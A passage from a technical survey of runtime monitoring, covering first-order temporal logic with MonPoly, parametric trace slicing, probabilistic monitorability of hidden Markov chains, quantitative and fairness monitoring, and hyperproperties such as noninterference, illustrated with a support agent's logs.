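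Negation can make a set of data values infinite, as with "files that nobody has approved". The tool *DejaVu* represents sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no choices about the bits that encode a value. Complements are very efficient to compute in this representation, so DejaVu can handle negation easily.

The restriction to the past excludes some rules. In LTL, every safety property can be written as "always" followed by a condition on the past and present, but some safety properties in first-order temporal logic cannot. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, leaves open whether rules about a limited stretch of the past are enough to describe realistic attacks. Recursive rules could be used instead, and could follow a chain of any length in which each process starts the next.

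### Formulas that finite tables can evaluate

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines data with the time intervals of MTL. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a monitor for formulas of the form $G\varphi$, where every future operator in $\varphi$ has a deadline. At each step, the monitor computes the values that satisfy $\neg\varphi$, which are the violations. For R5, the output would name the wrongly deleted files.

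In the following log, which adapts their example, the numbers identify support tickets. The agent must answer each ticket less than 6 seconds after it arrives.

| Time | New ticket | Answered ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 3 | none | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | none | none |
| 9 | 4 | none |
| 13 | none | 4 |

For each step, the monitor builds a table of the tickets that the agent answers within the next 6 seconds. The table for time 6 contains only ticket 1, so ticket 3 is a violation. The monitor can complete this table only at time 13, the first step after the 6 seconds are over.

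Storing every intermediate result as a table works only if each one is finite. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (2017) how their tool MonPoly checks this from the form of the formula. It rejects future operators without deadlines and restricts negation and quantifiers. The formula for violations of R5 meets these conditions:

$$delete(f) \;\wedge\; \neg\exists p\;O\,(approve(p,f) \wedge entitled(p,f))$$

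The table of files deleted at this step is finite, and the negated part only removes rows from it.

MonPoly rejects a similar-looking formula for the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days:

$$publish(r) \;\wedge\; \neg F_{[0,6]}\,approve(m,r)$$

If nobody approves report $r$, this formula is true for every possible value of $m$. MonPoly assumes an infinite supply of values, so the table would need infinitely many rows. The repair is to add a quantifier inside the negation:

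$$publish(r) \;\wedge\; \neg F_{[0,6]}\,\exists m\;approve(m,r)$$

The result is now a finite list of reports. The user has to make this change by hand. It corrects the formula's meaning as well as its form, because the rejected formula counts a violation for each manager who does not approve, and so in effect requires every manager to approve.

In other cases, a program can find an equivalent formula that works. One example is "the agent deletes file $f$ now, and $f$ was unlocked at some point in the last minute". Infinitely many possible files are unlocked at any time, because every file that isn't on the list of locked ones counts. The 2008 algorithm can restrict the search to files that the agent deletes within a minute of being unlocked, which gives a finite table. For database queries, *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) describes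 another approach, which replaces a query with two safe ones. One detects whether the original result is infinite, and the other computes the result if it is finite.

Passing MonPoly's check guarantees more than passing the classical test. A formula that passes MonPoly's check is a safety property, and the monitor eventually reports every violation. R2 passes the classical test, but MonPoly cannot handle it because "eventually" has no deadline. On a finite log, the user can add a deadline longer than the whole log, but this changes the meaning of the formula, and MonPoly may give no output until it has read the last entry.

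### One ordinary monitor per value

Parametric monitoring reuses the finite-state monitors from earlier sections. In *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011), Grigore Roşu and Feng Chen split a log into slices, one for each combination of values, and run an ordinary monitor on each slice. Suppose we apply R1 to each file separately, and the log is

$$approve(a),\; delete(b),\; delete(a)$$

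The slice for file $a$ is *approve, delete*, which satisfies R1, but the slice for file $b$ is just *delete*, which violates R1. The program reads the log only once and sends each event to the slices it belongs to.

The requirement holds if every slice satisfies it, but R5 requires approval from at least one entitled person. If we slice by file and person, a deletion of file $a$ goes to the slices for $a$ with Ann and for $a$ with Bob. If only Ann approved the file, Bob's slice contains a deletion without an approval, and the monitor reports a false violation. The operator can instead slice by file alone and discard approvals from people who were not entitled to give them.

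Slicing also allows a large log to be divided among machines. In a project with Google, researchers sliced two years of logs, containing more than 26 billion events, and ran MonPoly on each slice separately.

### When memory grows without limit

The number of monitors grows with the number of value combinations, and deleting finished monitors is not always safe. If file $a$'s monitor reports "satisfied" after an approval and the monitoring program keeps no record of this, a later deletion of $a$ starts a new monitor, which reports a false violation. The monitoring program can safely discard its record of a value only if no later relevant event will involve that value. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) considers monitors for programs whose memory is cleaned up automatically, where an object's monitors can be deleted once the program can no longer use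 the object. An operator can do something similar for R5 by giving every file a permanent, unique identifier, so that the record of a file can be discarded once the agent has deleted the file.

The files that people have approved but the agent has not deleted can still accumulate. No algorithm can avoid this, because distinguishing the $2^k$ possible sets of approved files takes at least $k$ bits. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach also give a formula for which any monitor must store more and more values, and they leave open whether an algorithm can recognise all such formulas. If the number of steps that share a timestamp is limited, the number of rows stored by the 2008 table-based algorithm is at most polynomial in the number of distinct values seen so far. The number of rows therefore does not keep growing when a long log involves only the same few files.

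Changing the rule can help more than changing the monitor. If approvals expire after 30 days, the monitor can discard older ones, and its memory stays bounded if the number of approvals in any 30-day period is limited.

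## Systems that behave randomly and requirements that yield numbers

A sound monitor may not report a violation while any continuation could still satisfy the requirement, however unlikely that continuation is. Under this rule, a monitor for R3 never reports anything. If the operator knows how likely each behaviour of the system is, they can relax the rule and accept, for example, one false alarm in a thousand runs. R8 needs a different relaxation. It concerns a number, the long-run average answer time, and a monitor may be able to estimate that number even if no prefix determines it.

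### Hidden Markov chains

The usual model of a random system is a hidden Markov chain. It has finitely many states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state produces outputs with fixed probabilities. The monitor receives the outputs but not the states, so it can only calculate how likely each state is.

Suppose the agent starts either healthy or broken, each with probability 1/2, and stays that way. Tickets keep arriving. A healthy agent answers all of them and a broken one answers none. The monitor cannot observe the mail server that sends the answers. It receives only a processor-load reading once a minute, which is *high* 75% of the time for a healthy agent, *high* 25% of the time for a broken one, and *low* otherwise.

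R3 is about the infinite future, but here it depends only on the agent's condition. Something similar is true of every finite Markov chain. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and visits each of them infinitely often. If we first combine the chain with a deterministic automaton for the requirement, the group determines, again with probability 1, whether the run meets the requirement. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) therefore labels each group good or bad, and the monitor has to work out from the outputs which kind the system ends up in.

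### Acceptance and rejection accuracy

Prasad Sistla, Miloš Žefran and Yao Feng studied this problem in 2011. Their project page, UIC's *CPS Project (NSF)*, describes two measures of a monitor that raises alarms:

- **Acceptance accuracy** is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm, given that the run is good. One minus this number is the rate of false alarms.
- **Rejection accuracy** is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm, given that the run is bad. One minus this number is the rate of missed violations.

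Sistla, Žefran and Feng used these measures to define two kinds of monitorability. Under the stricter definition, a single monitor must have both accuracies equal to 1. They call this "strong monitorability", which gives the word yet another meaning. Under the looser definition, both accuracies must be able to come as close to 1 as the operator likes. That is, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a monitor with

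$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{bad}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{good}) \le \varepsilon$$

The monitor may be different for each $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ usually means a longer wait.

In the load example, the odds that the agent is broken start at 1 to 1. Each low reading multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each high reading divides them by 3. After $k$ more low readings than high ones, the odds are $3^k$ to 1. The monitor can raise an alarm when $k$ first reaches a chosen threshold.

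| Lead $k$ | Probability that the agent is broken | False alarms on healthy agents | Average wait on broken agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 11% | 4 readings |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 10 readings |
| 10 | 99.998% | 0.002% | 20 readings |

A broken agent reaches any lead with probability 1, so the rejection accuracy is 1 in every row. The probability that a healthy agent ever reaches the lead is $3^{-k}$, which the operator can make arbitrarily small by increasing $k$. R3 is therefore monitorable in the looser sense, even though the monitor never observes an answer. Under the classical definition, the monitor could not report a violation even if it did observe answers.

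It is not monitorable in the stricter sense, because a healthy agent can produce any finite sequence of readings. If a broken agent occasionally logged an error code that a healthy agent never logs, the monitor could achieve perfect accuracy by waiting for that code.

### A system with a fixed error

Now suppose that only the first reading depends on the agent's condition, with the same probabilities as before. Each later reading is high half the time, whether the agent is healthy or broken. If the first reading is low, the agent is broken with probability 75%, and no later reading changes that.

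No monitor can get both error rates below 25% here. Let $a$ be the probability that a monitor ever raises an alarm after a low first reading, and $b$ the same probability after a high one. These do not depend on the agent's condition, because the later readings look the same either way. So

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{broken}) = 0.75a + 0.25b \qquad P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{healthy}) = 0.25a + 0.75b$$

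The difference between the two is $(a-b)/2$, which is at most 1/2. If both error rates were below 25%, the difference would have to be more than 1/2.

Restarting the agent may help, because if its condition survives a restart, each restart produces a new informative reading and the evidence accumulates as in the first example. Kiefer and Sistla point out that a monitor can exploit any difference in the output probabilities if it has many independent output sequences from the same chain. Some differences are never enough when the monitor has only one sequence.

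### When the probability settles

The probability, given the outputs so far, that the run is bad converges with probability 1 as outputs accumulate. A system is monitorable in the looser sense exactly when this limit is 0 or 1 on almost every run. The load example meets this condition. In the other example, only the first reading is informative, so the probability stops at 25% or 75%.

If the limit is always 0 or 1, the monitor can raise an alarm when the probability that the run is bad first exceeds 99.9%. Almost every bad run triggers this alarm. When the alarm is raised, the chance that the run is good is below 0.1%, so if half of all runs are good, at most 0.2% of good runs cause an alarm. A higher threshold reduces this share. If the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1 on some share of runs, the outputs of those runs could have come from a good run or a bad one, and any monitor will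 misclassify some of them.

Kiefer and Sistla give an equivalent test that an algorithm can run. They build two chains from the original, one that behaves like the bad runs and one that behaves like the good runs. The total variation distance between these chains is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of output sequences. The system is monitorable exactly when this distance is 1. If the distance $d$ is smaller, their proof implies that the larger of the two error rates is always at least $(1-d)/2$. The distance in the second example is 1/2, which gives the 25% from before.

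The algorithm checks whether the distance is 1 by solving a series of linear programs, and it takes polynomial time. This corrects the 2011 paper by Sistla, Žefran and Feng, which claimed that the looser kind of monitorability was undecidable for finite-state systems. Deciding the stricter kind is PSPACE-complete. It is harder because a monitor with perfect accuracy may raise an alarm only on outputs that no good run can produce. To find those outputs, an algorithm has to track sets of possible states, as it does for nondeterministic automata.

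### How many observations a monitor needs

A positive answer from the algorithm guarantees that suitable monitors exist but doesn't construct them, so Kiefer and Sistla also design two monitors. Both compare how likely the outputs are under each chain. One, like the monitor in the table above, continues until the evidence for a bad run reaches a threshold. It detects bad runs with probability 1, and the average time it takes to detect them grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

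The other monitor reads a fixed number of outputs and then decides. In the load example, it goes with the majority of the readings. The error rate is 3.4% after 11 readings and 0.6% after 21. No other monitor that reads the same number of outputs has a smaller sum of false-alarm and missed-violation rates.

The number of readings guaranteed to be enough can be far larger than the number needed. For a chain almost identical to the load example, the general formula and the constant that Kiefer and Sistla compute give about 4,700 readings for an error of 1%. They acknowledge that this constant may determine whether a monitor is practical, and leave improving it to future work.

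The number of readings a monitor needs depends more on how much good and bad behaviour differ than on the error rate. If a healthy agent's readings were high 51% of the time and a broken agent's 49%, the monitor would need several hundred times as many readings for the same accuracy. Counting high readings is not always enough, because two systems can produce the same number of them and differ only in the order.

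For larger systems, even calculating the current probabilities can be too slow. UIC describes a train in which each car's brakes fail to engage with probability 0.1. When a car's brakes fail, the other cars drag it along and the couplings may break. The system used in UIC's experiments has several million possible states. The monitor uses a particle filter, which simulates many copies of the system and favours those that fit the observed outputs.

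An operator can also set a threshold for the current risk instead of limits on error over the whole run. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) compares monitors that must separate safe from unsafe output sequences at one exact threshold with monitors that may give either answer when the risk falls in an inconclusive range between safe and unsafe. It reports that allowing this range made the monitors 2 to 5 times smaller.

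### When nobody knows the probabilities

These results depend on having the right model. Suppose a healthy agent's readings are high only 45% of the time because someone moved it to a faster server. Low readings then outnumber high ones in the long run, so they eventually lead by 5 for every healthy agent, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 100%.

Allowing a monitor to make errors doesn't make more properties monitorable if the monitor has no model of the system. In *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues require a monitor to stay within its error limits on every Markov chain, since the system could be any of them. They prove that exactly the same properties are then monitorable as without probabilities, however large the error limits are.

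Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects one run that meets the requirement. Some Markov chain produces that run with probability 1, so the monitor is always wrong on that chain. The same argument works for missed violations. A monitor that stays within its error margin on every chain therefore makes no mistakes. To monitor more properties, the operator has to give the monitor some information about the system or let it make random choices.

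Aceto and colleagues describe random monitors by Sistla and Srinivas that reject every violating run with probability 1 and accept every satisfying run with positive probability. For the requirement that from some point on the agent deletes nothing, $FG\,\neg delete$, the monitor can toss a coin at every deletion and reject the run on heads. If deletions never stop, it rejects with probability 1. If they stop after three, the probability that it stays silent, and so accepts the run, is 1/8. This works without a model of the system, but an operator would hardly tolerate false alarms on 7 out of 8 such runs.

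Even letting the monitor toss coins does not help with R3. If a monitor rejects every run with an unanswered ticket, we can leave a ticket open until the monitor has rejected with probability at least 1/2, then answer it. We leave the next ticket open until the probability reaches 3/4, and so on. Every ticket in the resulting run is answered, but the monitor rejects the run with probability 1.

Repeated runs are more useful. If an agent starts afresh every morning and a sound monitor checks each session, the share of sessions that the monitor accepts estimates the probability that a session meets the requirement, provided the requirement is completely monitorable. For other requirements, the verdicts give bounds. If the monitor accepts 62% of sessions, rejects 15% and gives no verdict on the rest, the estimated probability is between 62% and 85%, before allowing for sampling error.

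### Requirements as numbers

R8 requires the long-run average answer time to be below 20 seconds. An operator would usually rather see the average itself than a verdict. A quantitative property is a function that assigns a number to every run, such as the longest or average answer time. The properties in earlier sections are the special case where the number is 1 if the run meets the requirement and 0 otherwise.

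A monitor for a quantitative property outputs an estimate after every prefix. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) develops a theory of such monitors that includes ordinary monitoring as a special case. These monitors can improve their estimates with every event, and two monitors for the same property can differ in precision.

The longest answer time is well suited to this. Suppose the agent answers three tickets after 12, 45 and 8 seconds. The running maximum is then 12, 45 and 45. If a fourth ticket has gone unanswered for 50 seconds, the maximum is already at least 50. Each estimate is a lower bound on the value for the whole run, so the monitor never has to withdraw it. Over time the estimates approach the true value, but the monitor can never confirm that they have reached it, because a slower answer could always follow.

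The average has no such bound. Suppose the agent has answered 1,000 tickets in 10 seconds each. If every later answer takes 40 seconds, the running average reaches 20 after another 500 tickets and then approaches 40, but if every later answer takes 10 seconds, it stays at 10. Later answers can move the average toward either value after any prefix, however long, so every prefix is ugly and R8 fails the classical test, as R3 does.

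The long-run average may not exist. Suppose the agent alternates between phases of 10-second and 40-second answers, and each phase has twice as many tickets as the one before. The running average keeps moving between about 20 and 30 seconds, so R8 has to specify which number to use. The cautious choice is the limit of the highest values, which is 30 here.

### Safety and liveness for numbers

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) and its longer successor, *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023), extend the safety and liveness classes to such properties. A quantitative property is a safety property if, whenever a hypothesis of the form "this run's value is at least $v$" is wrong, some finite prefix of the run rules it out. It is a liveness property if, for every run whose value is below the maximum, there is a wrong hypothesis of this form that no finite prefix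 of the run rules out.

When the only values are 0 and 1, the hypothesis "at least 1" means that the run meets the requirement, so a prefix that rules it out is a bad prefix. The new definition of safety therefore agrees with the old one in this case. Replacing "at least $v$" with "at most $v$" in the definition gives co-safety.

| Quantity | A wrong "at least $v$" | A wrong "at most $v$" | Class |
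|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer time | some prefix rules it out | may never be ruled out | safety |
| Longest answer time | may never be ruled out | some prefix rules it out | co-safety |
| Long-run average | may never be ruled out | may never be ruled out | neither |

Setting a limit on the longest answer time turns it back into an ordinary requirement. For example, "at most 60 seconds" is R4, which is a safety property. Setting a limit on the average gives no such requirement if the limit is between the fastest and slowest possible answer times.

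### Precision and memory

More memory often allows a better estimate. To report the longest answer time exactly, a monitor needs two registers (memory cells that can each hold a number of any size), one for the current wait and one for the longest so far. A finite-state monitor has no registers, but it can record whether the longest wait is below 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds, and so on up to some limit. Below that limit, its estimate is within a factor of two. Extra states can make the steps finer or raise the limit.

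Registers involve a similar trade-off. Suppose an operator wants to know the largest number of tickets that any one customer has had open at once. A monitor whose registers only count, reset and compare can keep one count per customer plus the maximum. With fewer registers, it can track only some customers, which still gives a correct lower bound. Each extra register lets it track one more customer. Henzinger and Saraç prove that for some properties, every additional register improves precision.

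*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) distinguishes approximate monitoring from monitoring probabilistic properties. An approximate monitor gives an imprecise answer with a guarantee about how far off it can be. A monitor for a requirement that mentions probabilities can still give an exact answer. The survey cites Morris's counting algorithm as an early way to save memory. The algorithm stores a small number $c$ instead of the count and increases it with probability $2^{-c}$ at each event, so that $2^c - 1$ estimates the count. Counting exactly to a million takes 20 bits, while $c$ usually takes about 5. A single such counter has a typical error of about 70%.

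An operator who cannot monitor R8 can replace the long-run average with one that gives recent tickets more weight. Let $x_t$ be the latest answer time and

$$r_t = 0.01\,x_t + 0.99\,r_{t-1}$$

The requirement "$r_t$ never exceeds 20 seconds" is a safety property, since every violation is detectable as soon as it happens. It differs from R8 because a single value above 20 seconds violates it, even if the agent's long-run average is low.

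Averages like this are discounted sums. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026) shows that exact sound monitoring of them needs unbounded memory, whereas approximate monitoring has tight bounds. Reporting the exact value takes more and more memory because $r_t$ can gain two decimal places with every ticket. Rounding limits the memory needed. If the monitor rounds $r_t$ to the nearest 0.02 seconds, each step adds an error of at most 0.01 seconds and shrinks every old error by 1%, so the total error stays below one second. If answers never take more than 60 seconds, about 3,000 states are enough. The monitor can report a definite violation when its estimate exceeds 21 seconds, and a definite pass at that moment when the estimate is below 19.

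### Estimates with a confidence level

Randomness can also make R8 itself manageable. Suppose that answer times never exceed 60 seconds and that each is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the running average after 10,000 tickets is within about 0.8 seconds of the long-run average with probability at least 95%. If the running average is 18 seconds, the operator can be fairly confident that the agent meets R8. The monitor doesn't need a model of the probabilities, but it relies on the assumption that they stay the same.

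Monitors for fairness use the same idea. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a decision system behaves like a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. The monitor may observe the chain's states fully or only in part. After every event, it estimates how biased the system is and gives an error bound for a chosen confidence level. The bound tightens as the run gets longer.

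The specification language covers several common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires that two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who qualify, so the log must also record who qualified.

Henzinger and colleagues offer a pointwise error bound, which holds with the chosen confidence at any single time picked in advance, and a uniform error bound, which holds with that confidence at all times simultaneously. Suppose the support agent also decides on refunds, and approves 62% of requests from one group of customers and 56% from another. If the decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the following 95% bounds on the true gap in approval rates. The uniform column uses a simple method that divides the 5% risk among all possible times, and better methods give narrower bounds.

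| Requests from each group | Observed gap | Pointwise bound | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | ± 9.4 points | ± 19.1 points |
| 10,000 | 6 points | ± 3.0 points | ± 6.8 points |
| 20,000 | 6 points | ± 2.1 points | ± 4.9 points |

After 10,000 requests from each group, the pointwise bound rules out equal treatment but the uniform bound does not. An operator can use the pointwise bound if they planned a single check at that time. Someone who watches the monitor continuously and acts as soon as zero falls outside the interval needs the uniform bound, because with pointwise bounds they would, with probability 1, eventually raise an alarm about a fair system.

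The assumption of fixed probabilities is the weak point, because developers retrain decision systems and the applicants change. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) considers systems whose bias changes over time. In one of its models, each decision is a coin toss whose bias depends on the state of a hidden Markov chain, and the monitor sees only the results. With probability 1, the share of favourable decisions converges to the long-run average of the hidden bias. This average can hide large changes in the bias. For example, if the approval rate for one group alternates between 40% and 80% for equally long periods, the monitor's estimate approaches 60%, even though the actual rate is never 60%.

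Measuring the current bias requires giving recent decisions more weight. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* extends its discounted sums to random processes using confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at all times.

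## Requirements that compare several runs

R6 requires that replies to one customer do not depend on another customer's secrets. Suppose Ben asks the agent whether he can have a discount, the agent replies "yes", and Ann's file contains a secret that is either 0 or 1. This run alone is no evidence about R6, because an agent that never opens Ann's file could have produced it. A leak can be seen only by comparing two runs in which Ben sends the same messages but Ann's secret differs, and finding that Ben gets different replies.

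No set of allowed runs can express R6. An agent that always replies "yes" meets R6, as does one that always replies "no", so the set would have to contain all the runs of both. It would then also contain every run of an agent that reveals the secret by replying "yes" when the secret is 0 and "no" when it is 1.

### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system meets a hyperproperty if the set of all runs it can produce is one of those sets.

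HyperLTL extends LTL with two quantifiers, $\forall\pi$ ("for all runs $\pi$") and $\exists\pi$ ("there exists a run $\pi$"). The quantifiers come first, and an LTL formula follows that compares the runs event by event. A subscript shows which run a proposition refers to. Let $in$ be everything the agent receives except Ann's secrets, and let $out$ be its replies to Ben. If the agent is deterministic, we can write R6 as

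$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\;\big((out_\pi = out_{\pi'})\;W\;(in_\pi \neq in_{\pi'})\big)$$

Observational determinism requires the replies in any two runs to agree until the public inputs differ. Its formula does not include the secret, because only the secret could make a deterministic agent reply differently to the same public inputs.

A similar formula, $\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\,(G(in_\pi = in_{\pi'}) \to G(out_\pi = out_{\pi'}))$, is much harder to monitor. If two runs produce different outputs after equal inputs, their inputs could still differ later, which would make the formula true for that pair. No finite observation of infinite runs can therefore prove a violation.

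Observational determinism is too strict for an agent that chooses its wording at random, since two replies can then differ by chance. Noninterference requirements allow for this by asking whether a matching run exists. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, give a version called noninference:

$$\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'\;G\big(dummy_{\pi'} \wedge out_\pi = out_{\pi'}\big)$$

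For every run, there must be another run with the same replies in which a dummy value replaces the secret. For example, a messaging app must be able to behave the same way with an empty address book.

### How the runs arrive

The monitor now observes a finite set of prefixes. This set grows when an existing run continues or a new one begins. An observation is bad if every set of runs that extends it violates the hyperproperty, and good if every such set satisfies it. The hyperproperty is monitorable if every observation can grow into a good or a bad one.

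Agrawal and Bonakdarpour introduced this definition for HyperLTL in *Runtime Verification of k-Safety Hyperproperties in HyperLTL* (2016). They identified monitorable formulas by their form and gave the first monitoring algorithm, for some formulas that use only one kind of quantifier. In a $k$-safety hyperproperty, any violation can be demonstrated with at most $k$ runs. Observational determinism is an example with $k = 2$.

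Finkbeiner and colleagues, extending their 2017 conference paper, showed that the answer also depends on how the runs reach the monitor. A known number of runs may arrive in parallel, with the monitor receiving one event from each at a time, as when several copies of a program run side by side. Or the runs may arrive one after another, with or without a limit on their number. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) recommends the sequential model for a system whose sessions follow one another, as a support agent's usually do.

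| How runs arrive | Only $\forall$ | Only $\exists$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known number in parallel | depends on the LTL part | depends on the LTL part | depends on the LTL part |
| One by one, limited number | depends on the LTL part | depends on the LTL part | depends on the LTL part, and the verdict may have to wait for the last run |
| One by one, no limit | only violations | only satisfactions | usually no verdict |

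When the set of runs is known, $\forall$ is an "and" over those runs and $\exists$ is an "or", so the formula reduces to an ordinary LTL formula about all of them together. When the number of runs is unlimited, a monitor can never confirm a $\forall$ formula, unless the formula is trivially true, because later runs could violate it. Nor can it refute an $\exists$ formula, unless the formula is unsatisfiable, because later runs could satisfy it.

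New runs also make the test easier to pass. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) prove that a non-trivial $\forall$ formula is monitorable without a limit exactly when a bad observation exists. The runs in that observation could still arrive, whatever the monitor has seen so far. For example, $ticket \wedge X\,GF\,backup$ fails the classical test as a requirement on a single run but passes as a requirement on every run, because a later run could begin with an answer instead of a ticket. As with single runs, passing does not mean that the monitor checks the part about backups.

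Finkbeiner and colleagues state a stricter condition, under which it must be possible to extend any prefixes chosen for the quantified runs so that those same runs violate the requirement. This condition is too strict because it excludes observational determinism. If the first public inputs of two runs differ, those runs can never violate that requirement together, but two later runs still can.

### Why mixed quantifiers usually fail

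Noninference requires every run to have a partner, which is a run with a dummy secret and the same replies. If the monitor has seen a run without a partner, it can't report a violation, because the partner may appear later. If every run so far has a partner, it can't report satisfaction either, because the next run may lack one. The quantifier $\exists$ refers to the runs the system could produce, and a run's absence from the log does not show that the system could never produce it.

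Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, determine exactly when this happens for formulas of the form $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'\,G\,M$, where $M$ says whether the current events of the two runs match. Such a formula is non-monitorable exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every event has some event that matches it.
- At least one event does not match itself.

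The first condition implies that the set of all possible runs meets the requirement. That set extends every observation, so no observation is bad. The second condition implies that no observation is good, because we can extend all the observed runs to the same length and then add the same self-mismatching event to each, which leaves every run without a partner.

Noninference meets both conditions. Every event matches an event that has the same reply and a dummy secret, but an event with a real secret does not match itself.

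If the first condition fails, some event has no match, and a single run containing that event proves a violation. If the second fails, every run can be its own partner, and the requirement is trivially true.

### The cost of deciding

Finkbeiner and colleagues state that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete in the parallel and bounded models, and also in the unbounded model for formulas with only one kind of quantifier. The claim about the unbounded model conflicts with the result that deciding liveness is EXPSPACE-complete. By Chalupa and colleagues' condition, if an LTL formula $\psi$ is not trivially true, $\forall\pi\,\psi$ is monitorable exactly when $\psi$ has a bad prefix, which means that $\psi$ is not a liveness property. Checking whether $\psi$ is trivially true takes only polynomial memory, so if monitorability could also be decided in polynomial memory, liveness could be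 too, which contradicts its EXPSPACE-completeness.

In the other two models, the classical test for LTL is the special case of the problem with one run. The proof of the upper bound relies on Bauer's algorithm for that test, so it has the gaps described earlier and the bound remains unproven. For formulas that mix quantifiers, *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide monitorability when finite runs arrive without limit.

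### Reading the program's code

A monitor that knows which runs the system can produce may be able to prove that a missing partner run will never appear. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor "black-box" if it assumes nothing about the system, "gray-box" if it uses an approximate description of the system, and "white-box" if it uses an exact one. They apply gray-box monitoring to data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs.

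*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that grants benefits to employees who earn less than $10,000. The program asks for the exact salary, although it only needs to know whether it is below the limit. A program with one source of input is minimal if different inputs always give different outputs. If the log shows "yes" for 5,000, "no" for 11,000 and "yes" for 6,500, the first and third runs together prove a violation. This requirement uses only $\forall$, so a black-box monitor can check it.

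When the inputs come from several independent sources, each source must be minimal on its own. For any two values $x \ne y$ from one source, there must be some choice of the other inputs for which $x$ and $y$ give different outputs. The words "some choice" add an $\exists$, and Stucki and colleagues prove that black-box monitoring of this requirement fails if infinitely many inputs are possible.

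Their worked case is a toll road with three stations. The fee depends on the hour at which a car passes each station and on the number of passengers. The log contains two trips:

| Hour at station 1 | Hour at station 2 | Hour at station 3 | Passengers | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 770 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 616 |

The log alone is not enough to show a violation, because all the inputs differ and so do the fees. But the code uses each hour only to choose between a day rate and a night rate, and 20 and 2 are both night hours. Replacing one with the other at station 1 therefore doesn't change the fee, whatever the other inputs are. The station is collecting more than the program needs, so Stucki and colleagues' tool, Minion, reports a violation after the second trip.

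To do this, Minion first turns the code into a logical formula by symbolic execution, which follows the paths through a program using symbols in place of actual values. For each pair of observed values, it uses an automatic solver to check whether any choice of the other inputs would lead to different fees. If the solver proves for some pair that no choice would, the verdict is "violated". If it finds such a choice for every pair or cannot decide, the verdict stays "unknown".

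No algorithm can decide this kind of minimality for every program by checking the code before deployment. Minion only has to check the values that occur, and it may reach no verdict. It never reports "satisfied". Stucki and colleagues prove that even exact knowledge of the code does not make the requirement monitorable for a minimal program with infinitely many inputs.

On sets of 100 random trips, Minion took about 31 seconds to analyse the toll program and 0.6 seconds to find a violation. When a preprocessor had reduced each input to what was needed, checking took 30 to 51 seconds, depending on the settings, and the verdict was "unknown". Loops are harder to analyse, so either Minion follows them for a fixed number of iterations, which may make it miss violations, or the programmer supplies a condition that stays true in every iteration. The 2021 journal version, *Gray-box monitoring of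 hyperproperties with an application to privacy*, uses the same approach.

Chalupa and colleagues generalise the idea with generators, functions that construct extra runs for the monitor to use alongside the observed ones. If a generator produces every run that could serve as a partner and none matches, the monitor can report a violation. They tested this on 30 C and C++ programs with a form of noninterference, under which any public behaviour must be compatible with any secret. A monitor that searched for partners only among 200 observed runs wrongly reported violations for several programs, because matching runs were possible but had not occurred. Hsu, Oliveira Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties*, compare the same three levels of knowledge for enforcement.

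### Central and distributed monitors

When the runs take place on different machines, sending every event to one monitor creates a single point of failure and moves private data between machines. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) compares this setup with local monitors that exchange messages after each event. The paper assumes a fixed number of parallel runs and uses a logic with *min* and *max* repetitions, like those in $T^{lin}$.

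For every formula without *min*, they construct a central monitor that is sound and reports every violation. Their construction for local monitors gives the same guarantee but also requires that no quantifier over runs appear inside a repetition. This excludes, for example, the rule that whenever one server performs a certain action, some other server, possibly a different one each time, must perform it at the same step. The central monitor can handle this rule.

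Some formulas with mixed quantifiers qualify. Suppose three servers must meet a noninterference requirement like the one above, and the run on server 1 has no partner among the three. Each candidate partner fails at some event, either because it receives a secret or because its public behaviour differs from server 1's. Once the last candidate has failed, the violation is certain. But this verdict covers only the three observed runs and doesn't show that the agent leaks secrets, since a fourth run might have been the missing partner.

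### Getting two runs that match

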